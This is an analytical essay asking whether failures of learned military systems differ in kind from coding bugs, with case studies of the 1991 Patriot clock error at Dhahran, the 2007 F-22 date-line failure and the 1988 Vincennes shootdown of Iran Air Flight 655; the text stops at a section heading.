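# Whether the failures of learned military systems differ in kind from bugs in older weapons software

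## Bugs, learned systems and the meaning of a difference in kind

Armed forces have used software to track targets, identify aircraft and guide weapons since the Cold War, and for most of that time people wrote the rules the software followed. A learned system's behaviour comes mainly from numbers that a computer has fitted to examples. Armed forces now use such systems for tasks like picking out vehicles in aerial images. Both kinds of software fail, but people dispute whether learned systems fail in a new way or in the same way, only worse. The answer determines how far the inquiries, tests and repairs that engineers developed for older weapons will work for learned ones.

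GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, traces a Patriot battery's failure to stop a Scud missile at Dhahran in 1991 to a loss of precision in converting clock time. The auditors could examine the machine instructions that caused the error. Now suppose that an image classifier, a program that assigns labels to pictures, labels a farm lorry as a rocket launcher. An engineer who reads the code line by line finds nothing wrong, because the program multiplies and adds several million numbers in the right order, as its programmers intended.

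### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers had terms for such problems well before learned systems became common. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes three words that people mix up in ordinary speech. A failure occurs when a system stops doing what it is for. An error is an incorrect part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause, or supposed cause, of an error. A fault can lie dormant for years until some input or condition activates it.

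In a hypothetical altitude program, the programmer assumed that no aircraft would fly below sea level. The lack of code for negative altitudes is the fault. It does no harm until a pilot flies low over the Dead Sea and the program stores a nonsense height, which is the error. The system fails if that height reaches the autopilot, but the error goes unnoticed if a new reading overwrites it first.

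A bug, in the sense of a coding defect, is an instruction written by a person that makes a program violate its specification (the statement of what the system must do). Bugs are one type of fault, and the taxonomy covers much more. Avizienis and colleagues deliberately define failure against the system's function rather than its written specification, because a program can meet its specification and still do something unacceptable. The fault is then in the specification itself, perhaps an omission or an unwarranted assumption. People may recognise such a failure only from its consequences, and may continue to disagree about whether it was one.

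Bug-free code in the lorry case does not by itself make the failure a new one, because engineers already knew that a system could go badly wrong without a bug.

The terms "failure" and "error" fit the classifier more easily than "fault" does. The failure is the wrong label, and the error lies somewhere among the intermediate numbers, but the fault is harder to identify. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) keeps the older definitions and extends them, so that a fault may lie in the algorithm, the model's design or the quality of the data. The older definition of a fault as a supposed cause is loose enough to allow this, although "the data" is a much vaguer location for a fault than a machine instruction.

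Some writers would still call the mislabelled lorry a bug. Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Characterization in Machine Learning-based Systems*, count a learned function's malfunction on previously unseen data as a new type of bug. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, report that many experts would as readily call misclassification a feature of machine learning, because it follows from the statistical nature of the method. They worry that developers who announce that a skin-cancer detector is 94% accurate can then dismiss any single wrong diagnosis as expected, so that nobody answers for it. Keeping "bug" for defects in written instructions avoids settling the matter by choice of words, but it does not make the mislabelled lorry any more excusable.

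### Systematic and random failure

Bearings wear out at random, so engineers cannot predict the day one will fail, but they can measure the failure rate over many bearings and plan around it. Software does not wear out, and its failures are systematic. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014), an entry in the official vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines a systematic failure as one that follows deterministically from a certain cause and can be eliminated only by changing the design, the procedures, the documentation or something similar. Replacing the part with an identical one does not help, because the new part has the same flaw.

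Software failures belong to this class. A program given the same input in the same internal state will fail in the same way each time. Designers can guard against worn components by installing two or three identical units and trusting that they will not all break at once. But identical copies of a program all contain the same fault, so Avizienis and colleagues say that tolerating a reproducible design fault requires separate designs. According to notes in the commission's safety standard, reproduced in a mailing-list post titled *Systematic and random error in systems*, engineers can quantify random hardware failure rates with reasonable accuracy but cannot do so for systematic failures, because the events that lead to them are hard to predict.

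Software failures can still look random. Most faults that survive in large programs are what Avizienis and colleagues call elusive, meaning that they are triggered only by a rare combination of internal state and outside requests, which an investigator may struggle to reproduce. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, gives the example of a race condition, in which two parts of a program access the same variable at the wrong moment. The cause is fixed, but the timing that triggers it varies.

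It is tempting to put learned systems on the random side, since their makers describe them with percentages. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, shows why that is a mistake for a model that no longer changes once training is over. Such a model is a fixed function $f$. The same picture will always get the same answer, right or wrong, so its wrong answers are as systematic as those of a rounding error. Chance comes in through the pictures that happen to arrive. Pai writes the probability of failure as

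$$\Pr(f(x)\neq y)=\sum_{x\in X}\mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr\nolimits_X(x)$$

Here $X$ is the set of possible inputs and $y$ is the correct answer for $x$. $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ is 1 if the model gets $x$ wrong and 0 otherwise, and $\Pr_X(x)$ is how often $x$ occurs. Only $\Pr_X(x)$ involves chance.

Suppose a classifier mislabels 1% of vehicles in clear weather and 50% in snow. If 1% of its pictures show snow, its overall failure rate is about 1.5%. In a place where 60% show snow, the rate is about 30%, though nothing has broken and the model's weights are the same. Such a gap between the training data and the conditions of use is called distribution shift, and it means that a quoted accuracy figure applies only to a model in a particular place.

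Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) point out in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that the chains of reasoning in generative text models are stochastic, so the same question can get different answers on different tries. Khlaaf goes further and describes machine-learning models in general as non-deterministic, which is hard to reconcile with Pai's account. Khlaaf and Pai are probably describing different systems. A text generator usually uses random numbers by design, while a frozen image classifier need not. Even in a text generator, the weights determine how likely each wrong answer is, so the tendency to err is still a property of the design.

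### How training produces behaviour

Somebody has to make the lorry classifier, and the order in which they do things explains where the written rule goes missing.

People first collect pictures and label each one with the right answer, such as lorry, launcher or tank. Engineers then choose a form for the function, now usually a neural network, which passes the numbers that make up a picture through many layers of multiplication and addition, with a simple non-linear step between layers. The numbers the network multiplies by are its weights. They start out more or less random, so the network's first answers are too.

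Next comes the loss function, a formula that turns wrongness into a single number. A common one takes the probability $p$ that the network gave to the correct label and computes $-\ln p$. If the network gave "lorry" a probability of 0.2 for a picture of a lorry, the loss is about 1.6. At 0.9 it is about 0.1. For each weight $w$ the computer works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss $L$, and shifts the weight a little in the better direction:

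$$w \leftarrow w-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The step size $\eta$ is small, and the computer repeats the adjustment many times over the whole collection. When results on pictures held back from training look good enough, the engineers freeze the weights and install the model.

In this process, people write the labels, the network architecture, the loss function and the training code, and they can make ordinary mistakes in any of these. An annotator who marks fifty lorries as launchers has made a mistake very close to a bug. But no one writes down what makes something a launcher. Morovati and colleagues write that developers encode the logic directly in traditional software, whereas in a learned system an algorithm learns a complex function from the data and then applies it to cases it has never seen.

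Carmakers ran into this problem early because their safety standard, ISO 26262, assumes that engineers specify each component completely and then check every refinement of the design against that specification. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) questions how pedestrian recognition could be specified, and argues that a training set cannot serve as the specification because it covers only the pictures in it, while a specification covers a potentially infinite range of cases. A model's agreement with its training set also proves little, since training aims to produce that agreement.

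*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) notes that a learned component still has several levels of specification, some of which may satisfy the standard. "Identify pedestrians" is a requirement, and a classifier that misses one has violated it. Engineers can also write down partial truths, such as that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, and use them to throw out false detections. But no intermediate specification connects a requirement like "identify rocket launchers" to a weight of 0.37 in the fortieth layer, so a reviewer has nothing to check that weight against, and the weight alone is neither right nor wrong.

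### Opacity in practice and in principle

The lack of a written rule also makes the system hard to understand. A system is opaque if its users, or even its developers, cannot see how it gets from inputs to outputs. Drawing on Jenna Burrell's 2016 work on opaque algorithms, Wood and Rebera (2026) note in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that opacity depends on the person as well as the machine, and they distinguish two senses of the word.

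A system is opaque in practice when someone with enough skill and time could follow it, but the people at hand cannot. They may lack the training, or there may be too many connections to trace in a model that its makers will replace within weeks. A system is opaque in principle when no human can understand it, for example because its layers have no meaning that a person can identify, or because it rewrites its own program while running. Wood and Rebera hold that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both senses. They say that small learned models can be transparent and that hand-coded symbolic AI generally is.

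Only opacity in principle separates learned systems from older software. Weapons engineers have long dealt with opacity in practice, since few people could read through the millions of lines of code in a modern combat aircraft. The claim that learned systems are opaque in principle is less secure than it sounds. *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, an article in the Canadian Journal of Philosophy, allows that in a sense such networks are not opaque at all. Anyone with the file can print every weight and redo the calculations by hand, though they would still lack a translation of those calculations into reasons. Wood and Rebera themselves count mathematics that people do not yet understand among the sources of in-principle opacity, and people could come to understand it.

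### What "different in kind" could mean

People who disagree about learned weapons are often answering different questions, because "different in kind" can mean at least three things. The division into these meanings is a working one for comparing learned and hand-written military software, and does not come from any standard.

(a) **Make-up.** A learned system's failure consists of something different from a coding defect. In a coding defect, a written instruction departs from what the specification requires. The mislabelled lorry involves no such instruction. This is nearly true by definition, but it shows less than it first appears to, because specification faults also produce failures without a defective instruction. In the learned case, however, the particular answer did not follow from any rule, right or wrong.

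(b) **Methods.** On this reading, learned systems differ in kind if the existing ways of finding, preventing and repairing faults stop working. This reading has practical consequences, and evidence can count for or against it. Pan and colleagues argue that established reliability methods still apply so long as engineers reinterpret terms like "stress", "exposure" and "repair", which may now mean retraining a model. They keep failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part can fail and what would follow. Khlaaf rejects that method for AI, arguing that it was built for parts that fail at random, but recommends another older method, the system-level approach of the US military safety standard MIL-STD-882E.

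(c) A higher **toll**, meaning more frequent or larger accidents, would matter greatly to the people harmed, but it would still be a difference of degree. A faster car that kills more pedestrians is still causing the same kind of collision. The theory of normal accidents attributes such accidents to unforeseen interactions inside complex systems, largely regardless of how any one part was made.

The lack of an explicit rule in a learned system would be of only philosophical interest if investigators could still find the causes of failures, testers could still catch flaws and engineers could still fix them. The case for a difference in kind therefore rests mostly on whether these methods still work.

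Few real weapons are learned from end to end, which complicates the comparison. Cooper and colleagues observe that learned parts sometimes replace rule-based software, sometimes work beside it and sometimes sit inside it. Wood and Rebera imagine an autonomous weapon that contains an opaque object-identification model. Written code in such a weapon may well handle the navigation, the timing and the rule that permits a launch. If the model produced a wrong label, the fault would come from outside that code, which would process the label correctly. So the comparison is often between components of one weapon.

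Even the border between components is partly a matter of choice. Pai gives the example of an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a restricted area. A neural network looks for No Entry signs in video from a forward camera, and a written rule confirms a sign only if enough of twelve successive results are positive. Pai counts that rule as part of the learned component, but an earlier description of the same system put it in the braking controller. If the threshold were set badly and an aircraft rolled past a sign, this would count as a failure of the learned component under Pai's division, but as a failure of ordinary software under the earlier one.

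## Two defects in written code: Dhahran and the date line

People wrote every rule that mattered in the Patriot battery at Dhahran, and after the battery failed, GAO's auditors could check the computer's arithmetic by hand. A defect in hand-written code also forced a flight of F-22 fighters to turn back over the Pacific in 2007, but the Air Force has published almost nothing about the cause, so that case is much weaker evidence.

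### The Patriot's clock

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and launches interceptors at them. On 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. The strike killed 28 soldiers and wounded 98, according to The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted*, which draws on internal Army documents. Alpha Battery, the Patriot unit covering the nearby air base, did not fire.

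GAO describes what the battery should have done. The radar first searches its whole beam. When it detects something with the characteristics of a Scud, the computer predicts where the object will be at the next look and then processes only the echoes from that patch of sky, called the range gate. If the object appears inside the gate, the computer confirms it as a Scud and keeps tracking it. If nothing appears there, the computer dismisses the detection as false and the battery does not engage (Saǧlam, 2016, *Deadly Round-Off Error*).

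The prediction depends on the Scud's speed and the time since the radar last detected it, so an error in the time puts the gate in the wrong place. The Patriot's computer counted time in whole tenths of a second from when its crew switched it on. The prediction required the time in seconds, so the computer multiplied the count by one tenth.

One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal. It comes out as 0.000110011001100..., and the pattern never ends. The computer was a 1970s design whose registers, the small stores in which a processor does its arithmetic, held only 24 bits. It kept 23 binary places and dropped the rest, which left its version of one tenth too small by a factor of $2^{-20}$, or about one part in a million. For each tick of the clock the shortfall was

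$$0.1\times 2^{-20}\approx 0.000000095\ \text{second.}$$

Alpha Battery had been running for more than 100 hours when the Scud arrived. A hundred hours is 3.6 million ticks, and the shortfall over that time is

$$3{,}600{,}000\times 0.1\times 2^{-20}\approx 0.3433\ \text{second.}$$

A ballistic missile travels far in a third of a second. GAO calculated how far the gate would drift from the target as the hours passed. The last column below repeats the calculation using the Scud speed given elsewhere in the same report, about Mach 5 (3,750 mph).

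| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Gate shift in GAO's table (metres) | Gate shift at Mach 5 (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 46 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 115 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 276 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 414 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 575 |

The two columns disagree because GAO's figures are not quite consistent. Dividing 687 metres by 0.3433 second gives a target speed of about 2,000 metres per second, and the other rows give much the same. But 3,750 mph is only 1,676 metres per second, and at that speed the gate would have shifted about 575 metres. GAO does not explain the difference. The auditors, or the Army officials who supplied the figures, probably assumed a faster Scud for the table. *The Patriot Air Defense System*, an appendix to a US Army history of the war, puts the missile's final speed at Mach 6, which is 2,012 metres per second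 at GAO's rate of 750 mph per Mach number.

The main conclusion does not depend on which speed is right. Patriot officials told GAO that the system would not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 percent. Israeli crews had measured a shift of 20 percent after eight hours, and the shift grows in proportion to running time, so it would reach 50 percent after about 20 hours. After 100 hours the shift would have been 250 percent, five times the limit.

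### Why the errors stopped cancelling

The computer scientist Robert Skeel noticed a flaw in this explanation soon after GAO reported. To track a missile, the computer needs the time between two radar pulses, not the time since start-up. If it converts both pulse times with the same short version of one tenth, both come out short by almost the same amount, and subtracting one from the other removes nearly all of the error. For two pulses one second apart, the interval would be wrong by a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels about two millimetres.

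According to Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (SIAM News, July 1992), further inquiries found that programmers had altered the software several times to handle ballistic missiles. At least one alteration added a subroutine, a reusable block of code, that converted clock time more accurately. The program needed this conversion in about half a dozen places, but the programmers did not insert the call in all of them. The computer therefore subtracted the time of one pulse, converted the old way, from the time of another, converted the new way. After 100 hours, it would have calculated a one-second interval as 1.3433 seconds and looked for the Scud several hundred metres too far along its path.

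On this account, an improvement caused the failure. If the programmers had kept the crude conversion everywhere, the timing error would not have stopped Alpha Battery from tracking the Scud.

Skeel does not say whom he asked, and GAO does not mention any missing calls. Still, his account fits the evidence well. An error of $2^{-20}$ reproduces GAO's clock errors to the fourth decimal place. GAO's finding that the shift grew with running time is also hard to explain unless something had stopped the errors from cancelling. Army papers quoted by The Seattle Times offer weaker support. In them, the Patriot programme office wrote that it had attached no significance to the correction because nobody had seen related tracking problems before. That would make sense if the wartime changes introduced the mismatch, but peacetime crews would rarely have run a battery long enough to notice such problems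 anyway.

Saǧlam cites Skeel but says that the missing calls increased an inaccuracy that already mattered. Skeel's arithmetic does not support that reading, because the error in the interval would have been negligible if the new call had been inserted everywhere or nowhere.

Ladkin (2015), in *Causal Analysis of the 1991 Patriot Missile System Failure*, works only from GAO's report and finds two faults. The software converted the number poorly, and it calculated with the time since start-up when another quantity, such as the time since the current radar scan, would have worked. Correcting either fault alone would have prevented the miscalculation, and Ladkin finds nothing in the causal chain by itself that makes one more important than the other. Ranking them takes a view of what good software engineering requires.

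The missing calls Skeel describes are a third candidate. So even here, with the code available and the arithmetic settled, people can disagree about which defect was "the" bug. But they would be choosing from a short list of specific places in the program, and a change at any one of them would have been enough.

It is less clear whether the program broke its specification. Ladkin points out that GAO never says whether the requirements set a limit on running time. The designers plainly did not expect a battery to run for four days, but they may not have written a limit into the requirements. If Skeel is right, the missing calls are a bug in the narrow sense, because the programmers meant to use the better conversion and left it out in some places. On GAO's account alone, the fault lies closer to the specification.

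### A system built for another war

The Army had planned to use the Patriot in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2. Crews were to move often to avoid detection, so a battery would operate for only a few hours in one place. In those conditions the defect would have been nearly harmless, even with the mismatched conversions. After four hours of running, the clock is off by 0.0137 second, during which an aircraft at Mach 2 travels about nine metres.

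In Saudi Arabia and Israel, commanders generally put the batteries in permanent positions to guard airfields, ports and cities, and the targets were Scuds. Target speed rose by a factor of 2.5, from Mach 2 to Mach 5, and running time at Dhahran rose by a factor of about 25, from four hours to 100. The gate's shift is proportional to both, so it grew from nine metres to 575.

The Army issued the Patriot to its units in Europe in 1985, when it could shoot down only aircraft. Units with software for use against ballistic missiles were ready in 1988, and GAO counts six further modifications during the Gulf War. Saǧlam, drawing on Theodore Postol's criticism of the Patriot's record, quotes the commander of the US Patriot crews in Israel as saying that his side had made changes in two weeks that would normally have taken two years. On that kind of schedule, a programmer who has to find every use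 of an old conversion in a program of more than a million lines can easily miss one.

### Fourteen days in February

The Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, which looked after the software, received the Israeli data on 11 February 1991, two weeks before the attack. Officials thought the Israeli experience was atypical because they assumed other users did not run their systems for eight hours or more at a time. They still confirmed the loss of accuracy, wrote a correction, and released the new version on 16 February.

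Army officials did not use the data to work out how long a Patriot battery could run before it became useless. A simple calculation would have put the limit at about 20 hours, because a range gate that shifts 20 percent in eight hours shifts 50 percent in 20.

On 21 February the Project Office sent Patriot users a message saying that very long run times could shift the range gate and that a software change was on its way. It did not specify how long "very long" was. Officials told GAO they had presumed nobody would run a battery long enough for it to lose its targets, so they saw no need for more detailed guidance. The Seattle Times story reported that the Army sent no alert bulletins at all. The message probably did go out, since GAO reported later and had interviewed the Project Office, but a crew that read it would not have learned the run-time limit or the remedy.

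The remedy was to reboot the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. Crews usually shut the computers down briefly after several hours, according to the Army papers, but they did not know that skipping the break could blind the radar.

Alpha Battery did not reboot. Its computer had been running for more than 100 hours on 25 February, so the crew must have started it by the 21st, about when the warning went out. On GAO's figures, the battery would have lost the ability to track a Scud within the first day, and would then have defended Dhahran for more than three days without that ability. One reboot at any time in the last 20 hours before the attack would have brought the gate back within the limit.

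The correction was on its way by then. Saǧlam, following Aviation Week, writes that the cassettes left the United States on 23 February and reached Riyadh on the 24th, without the highest delivery priority. The Seattle Times also reports that the new software was in Saudi Arabia on the 24th. GAO says that the software reached Dhahran on the 26th, the day after the attack, and that the Army attributed the delay to the time needed to arrange air and ground transport in a war. These dates are compatible if the cassettes took two days to get from Riyadh to Dhahran.

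The Army might have found the drift earlier if it had recorded what its batteries did. The Patriot had no built-in recorder. There were portable recorders, 14 for 26 batteries in Saudi Arabia and Israel by Saǧlam's account, but US commanders decided not to use them because they feared that a recorder could shut the system down without warning. Israeli commanders used theirs and shared the data.

For the same reason, no recording shows what Alpha Battery's computer did that night. Army investigators concluded that the exact reason for the failure would never be known for sure and called the software the most likely explanation. GAO states as fact that the software caused the failure, and its confidence seems justified, because a computer that had run that code for 100 hours would have misplaced the gate for any incoming Scud. The failure was systematic, and anyone who knew how long the computer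 had been running could have predicted it.

The evidence does not show that a working clock would have saved the barracks. Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all, and Saǧlam reports that GAO later found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about nine percent of the war's engagements.

### The F-22s turn back

The US Air Force sent its newest fighter, the F-22 Raptor, overseas for the first time in February 2007. Twelve left Langley Air Force Base in Virginia on 7 February, as DeMayo (2007) reported for the base in *Raptors released for first real-world deployment*. They stopped at Hickam Air Force Base in Hawaii and set out on 10 February for Kadena Air Base on Okinawa, a flight of about 12 hours, but returned to Hickam.

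The Air Force's statements are short. *Software issues force Raptors to turn back* (Cole, 2007) quotes the one issued on 13 February. In it, the Air Force reported that a "navigation software issue" had been discovered on the way and that all the aircraft had returned safely, and the general in command called the matter minor. A week later, the Air Force press release *Raptors arrive at Kadena* (Johnson, 2007) added that the service had corrected the problem and that ten F-22s had landed on Okinawa on 17 and 18 February. Johnson dates the failed flight to 11 February, perhaps because it was already the 11th in Okinawa.

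Neither statement mentions the International Date Line. When FlightGlobal asked about rumours that the line had caused the trouble, the Air Force confirmed a navigation software problem but refused to discuss specific systems or locations, citing operational security.

Most of the dramatic detail comes from Don Shepperd, a retired Air Force major general who appeared on CNN on 24 February. Defense Industry Daily's *F-22 Squadron Shot Down by the International Date Line* reprints his remarks. He said that "all systems dumped" at the date line, meaning navigation, fuel systems and part of the communications. By his account, the pilots tried and failed to reset their computers, and the tanker aircraft that were to refuel them on the way led them back to Hawaii. He blamed an error in a couple of lines of code, which he said engineers fixed within 48 hours. Shepperd was not on the flight and named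 no source for these details.

The Air Force later supported much of Shepperd's story. In The Honolulu Advertiser's *Raptor glitches being fixed* (2007), an Air Force colonel describes a "navigation anomaly" that disabled several computer systems. The newspaper reports that the fault crippled navigation and hindered communications, that several pilots tried to reboot without success, and that one pilot reached the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, from the air. "All systems" therefore looks like an exaggeration, since a pilot who can call the manufacturer still has a working link. Only Shepperd reports the loss of the fuel systems.

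Accounts also differ on how many aircraft were involved. The Air Force's first statement gives 12 on the flight, and the Honolulu Advertiser's later story gives six. In a longer transcript copied out by a forum user called slatr, the CNN presenter said six and then, a few sentences later, eight. The most likely explanation for the 12 and the six comes from IT World Canada, which spoke to a spokesman for Air Combat Command, the part of the Air Force that equips fighter units. It reported that a dozen jets were on the way to Japan when the navigation systems of six malfunctioned, and that the whole squadron then turned back. Nobody seems to have explained the CNN presenter's figure of eight.

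### What went wrong at the line

Neither the Air Force nor Lockheed had explained the failure when Government Executive's *Raptor's Roost* looked into it in April 2007, and no official account of the cause has appeared since. Press reports have described two different mechanisms.

Time wrote that the F-22's 1.7 million lines of code contained no instructions for crossing the date line. It suggested that the change of date had disrupted the receivers for GPS, the satellite navigation system, which need precise times and dates. This explanation is doubtful as stated, because GPS satellites broadcast a single time scale for the whole world, and a receiver crossing the Pacific has no need to change its date.

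The Register's *US Superfighter software glitch fixed* (2007) blamed the switch in longitude from 180 degrees west to 180 degrees east at the 180th meridian. Suppose a program stores west as negative numbers. An aircraft that moves from 179.9° W to 179.9° E has travelled a fifth of a degree, but subtracting the two numbers gives 359.8 degrees. Any speed or heading calculated from that result would be wrong, and so would anything that depended on it. A programmer can prevent this with a line or two of code, which fits Shepperd's remark about a couple of lines. The explanation is a plausible guess, but The Register cites nobody who had seen the program.

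The date line probably triggered the failure, although Lockheed denied it. Its officials told Burnett and Cobbs (2007), whose Orlando Sentinel story is reproduced in the blog post *Perhaps They Should Have Tested More*, that the glitch had only happened to occur there. But Air Force officials told Time that the anomalies began about a third of the way through the flight, which is close to where the aircraft would have crossed the line. Hawaii lies near 158° W and Okinawa near 128° E, so a westbound aircraft meets the 180th meridian after roughly 22 of the 74 degrees between them, or 30 percent of the way. Which instruction was wrong or missing remains unknown outside the Air Force and its contractors.

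### What the two failures share

In both cases an engineer could fix the fault at a particular place in the code. This is beyond dispute for the Patriot, because GAO's auditors read the instructions and checked the Army's correction by redoing the key calculations. The evidence for the F-22 is indirect. The Air Force told The Honolulu Advertiser that engineers found the problem within hours, and Air Combat Command then put the same patch on all 87 aircraft in the fleet. If the press accounts are right, both faults were omissions, with the Patriot code missing some calls to a better conversion and the F-22 code missing any handling for the edge of the map.

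Both systems also met conditions that their programmers had not provided for, though the date line failure is harder to excuse. Running for four days against ballistic missiles was an improvisation that nobody planned for in the 1970s. The date line was on charts of the Pacific long before there were jet fighters, and anyone designing an aircraft for worldwide use could have expected it to cross the line.

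The F-22s ran identical software and failed together. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly separate units at once. The Register reports that the tankers' older navigation equipment kept working, which is how the fighters got home. The six Patriot batteries at Dhahran could also have failed together if all had run the same code for as long as Alpha Battery.

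The Patriot's error depended on how long its clock had been running, so a restart would have cleared it. The F-22 pilots did restart their computers, but the aircraft were still running the same program in much the same place over the ocean, so the fault remained and they had to turn back.

Both repairs were quick. Shepperd and Time both report that the F-22 fix took no more than 48 hours, and the jets were on Okinawa about a week after they had turned back. The Patriot office in Huntsville produced a corrected version five days after receiving the Israeli data, but that version took another ten days to reach Dhahran.

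## Two failures without a coding defect: the Vincennes and the 2003 Patriot

In July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard, while the ship's computers held the airliner's correct height and identification code. Engineers could fix the Patriot's clock and the F-22's navigation by changing code, but investigators found no such error in the Vincennes's software.

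The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links a long-range radar to computers that can track many aircraft at once and guide missiles towards them. The crew operated it from consoles in the ship's combat information centre.

### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

The Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner appeared. The gunboats had fired on the ship's helicopter, and at 06:43 GMT on 3 July the Vincennes and a frigate opened fire on them. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructs the next minutes from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

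At 06:47 Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 bound for Dubai, took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's airlines shared with its air force. The radar picked it up 47 nautical miles away, heading almost straight for the ship. An operator entered it as "unknown, assumed enemy", the standing label for aircraft coming from that coast.

The Vincennes's operators could not judge an aircraft's size from the radar, so they relied on IFF (identification friend or foe), a system that sends an aircraft a radio signal and receives a coded reply. Airliners and military aircraft both reply in Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. Flight 655 replied in Mode III with the code 6760 from take-off until the missiles hit it.

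The identification supervisor could also question an aircraft from a separate panel, which picked up replies only from a chosen patch of sky. He chose the patch by "hooking" the aircraft's symbol on his screen, but the patch did not follow the aircraft unless he moved it by hand. Fogarty's team concluded that he hooked the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it hooked for almost 90 seconds. At the speeds on the tapes, the airliner flew six to eight nautical miles in that time, while the patch stayed over the airport.

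The weather that morning carried radio signals unusually far, so a military aircraft on the ground could have answered the ship. The panel registered a Mode II reply with the code 1100. American intelligence associated that code with Iranian F-14 fighters, some of which had recently moved to Bandar Abbas. The supervisor announced a possible F-14, and another operator put the label "F-14" on the large screens.

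The main Aegis computers never made this mistake. They attached IFF replies to an aircraft only after matching them to its track, and for this one they recorded Mode III, code 6760, throughout. One officer jumped up and told the captain, Will Rogers, that the aircraft might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard.

Rogers told the task force commander that he would fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away. The commander agreed but told him to warn it first. The ship sent seven warnings on the military distress frequency and three on the international one, but none on air traffic control frequencies, according to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the Navy's history command. Nobody answered. At about the same time, one of the ship's guns jammed, and the crew turned the ship sharply at 30 knots to aim the other, which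 threw books and loose equipment off the consoles.

Rogers let the aircraft come within 20 miles without firing. At about 15 miles, a petty officer serving as tactical information coordinator began calling out that it was descending. About 20 to 30 seconds later, Rogers ordered the missiles fired. The table compares the altitudes on the ship's tapes with what crew members said afterwards.

| Distance (nautical miles) | Altitude on the tapes (feet) | What crew members recalled |
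|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 feet, the highest it reached |
| 20 | 10,000 | Descending |
| 15 | 11,000 | 7,700 feet |
| 12 | 12,370 | A report that it had dropped 5,000 to 6,000 feet |
| 10 | 12,950 | 7,800 feet |

The missiles struck at 13,500 feet, eight miles from the ship. The 7,800-foot figure was probably a real reading that the crew assigned to the wrong time, since the investigators found that the wreckage fell through that height 33 seconds after the first missile hit.

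The Pentagon's first public account repeated what the crew had believed. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, announced that the aircraft had been diving, had been outside the air corridor, and had been sending signals that identified it as an F-14. Fogarty's findings contradicted all three claims (Los Angeles Times, *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*).

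### The track number that changed

Captain Rogers had another explanation for the reported descent. Aegis gives each aircraft it tracks a four-digit number, and ships share these numbers over a radio link so that they can refer to the same aircraft. The Vincennes first listed the airliner as 4474. The frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, was also tracking it and reported it as 4131. Aegis matched the two tracks as one aircraft, kept 4131 and dropped 4474, but the consoles did not alert the operators to the change.

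According to Dotterway's 1992 master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, Rogers believed that another American ship, far off in the Gulf of Oman, then happened to give the number 4474 to a US Navy A-6 attack aircraft that was descending fast. In his account, he asked what 4474 was doing, and someone typed the number into a console instead of selecting the symbol on the screen. The console displayed the A-6, so Rogers heard that the aircraft he had asked about was coming down at more than 450 knots.

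Fogarty's own timeline supports Rogers's account, though an opinion in Fogarty's report seems to rule it out. The opinion is that no mix-up of tracks occurred on the link, because no two aircraft shared the number 4131, but Rogers's account depends on 4474. During the minute when the airliner reached the 20-mile mark, an operator called up 4474 for five seconds and got an aircraft 110 miles to the south-east, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Several of the crew later remembered the supposed F-14 flying at 445 or 450 knots, though the airliner's highest speed in the timeline is 385. Cox accepts that Rogers received a correct answer about the wrong aircraft.

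The changed number probably did mislead people, but it does not explain why the coordinator announced a descent. Track 4474 disappeared from the system about 40 seconds after the operator called it up, before the coordinator began those announcements at 15 miles. The change could account for the 450 knots and for the operators who thought the aircraft was already descending at 20 miles, since anyone who had read 11,900 feet under one number and then 10,500 under the other would naturally think so. Fogarty's team suggested that the coordinator had read out distances which others took for altitudes, or that he had confused the two figures on his display. Navy medical specialists added a psychological explanation, "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is certain of what is happening unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit. Dotterway thought the investigation had overemphasized stress.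 In her analysis, the crew failed to tell two aircraft apart because they had no working check that would have exposed the confusion.

### Did Aegis work?

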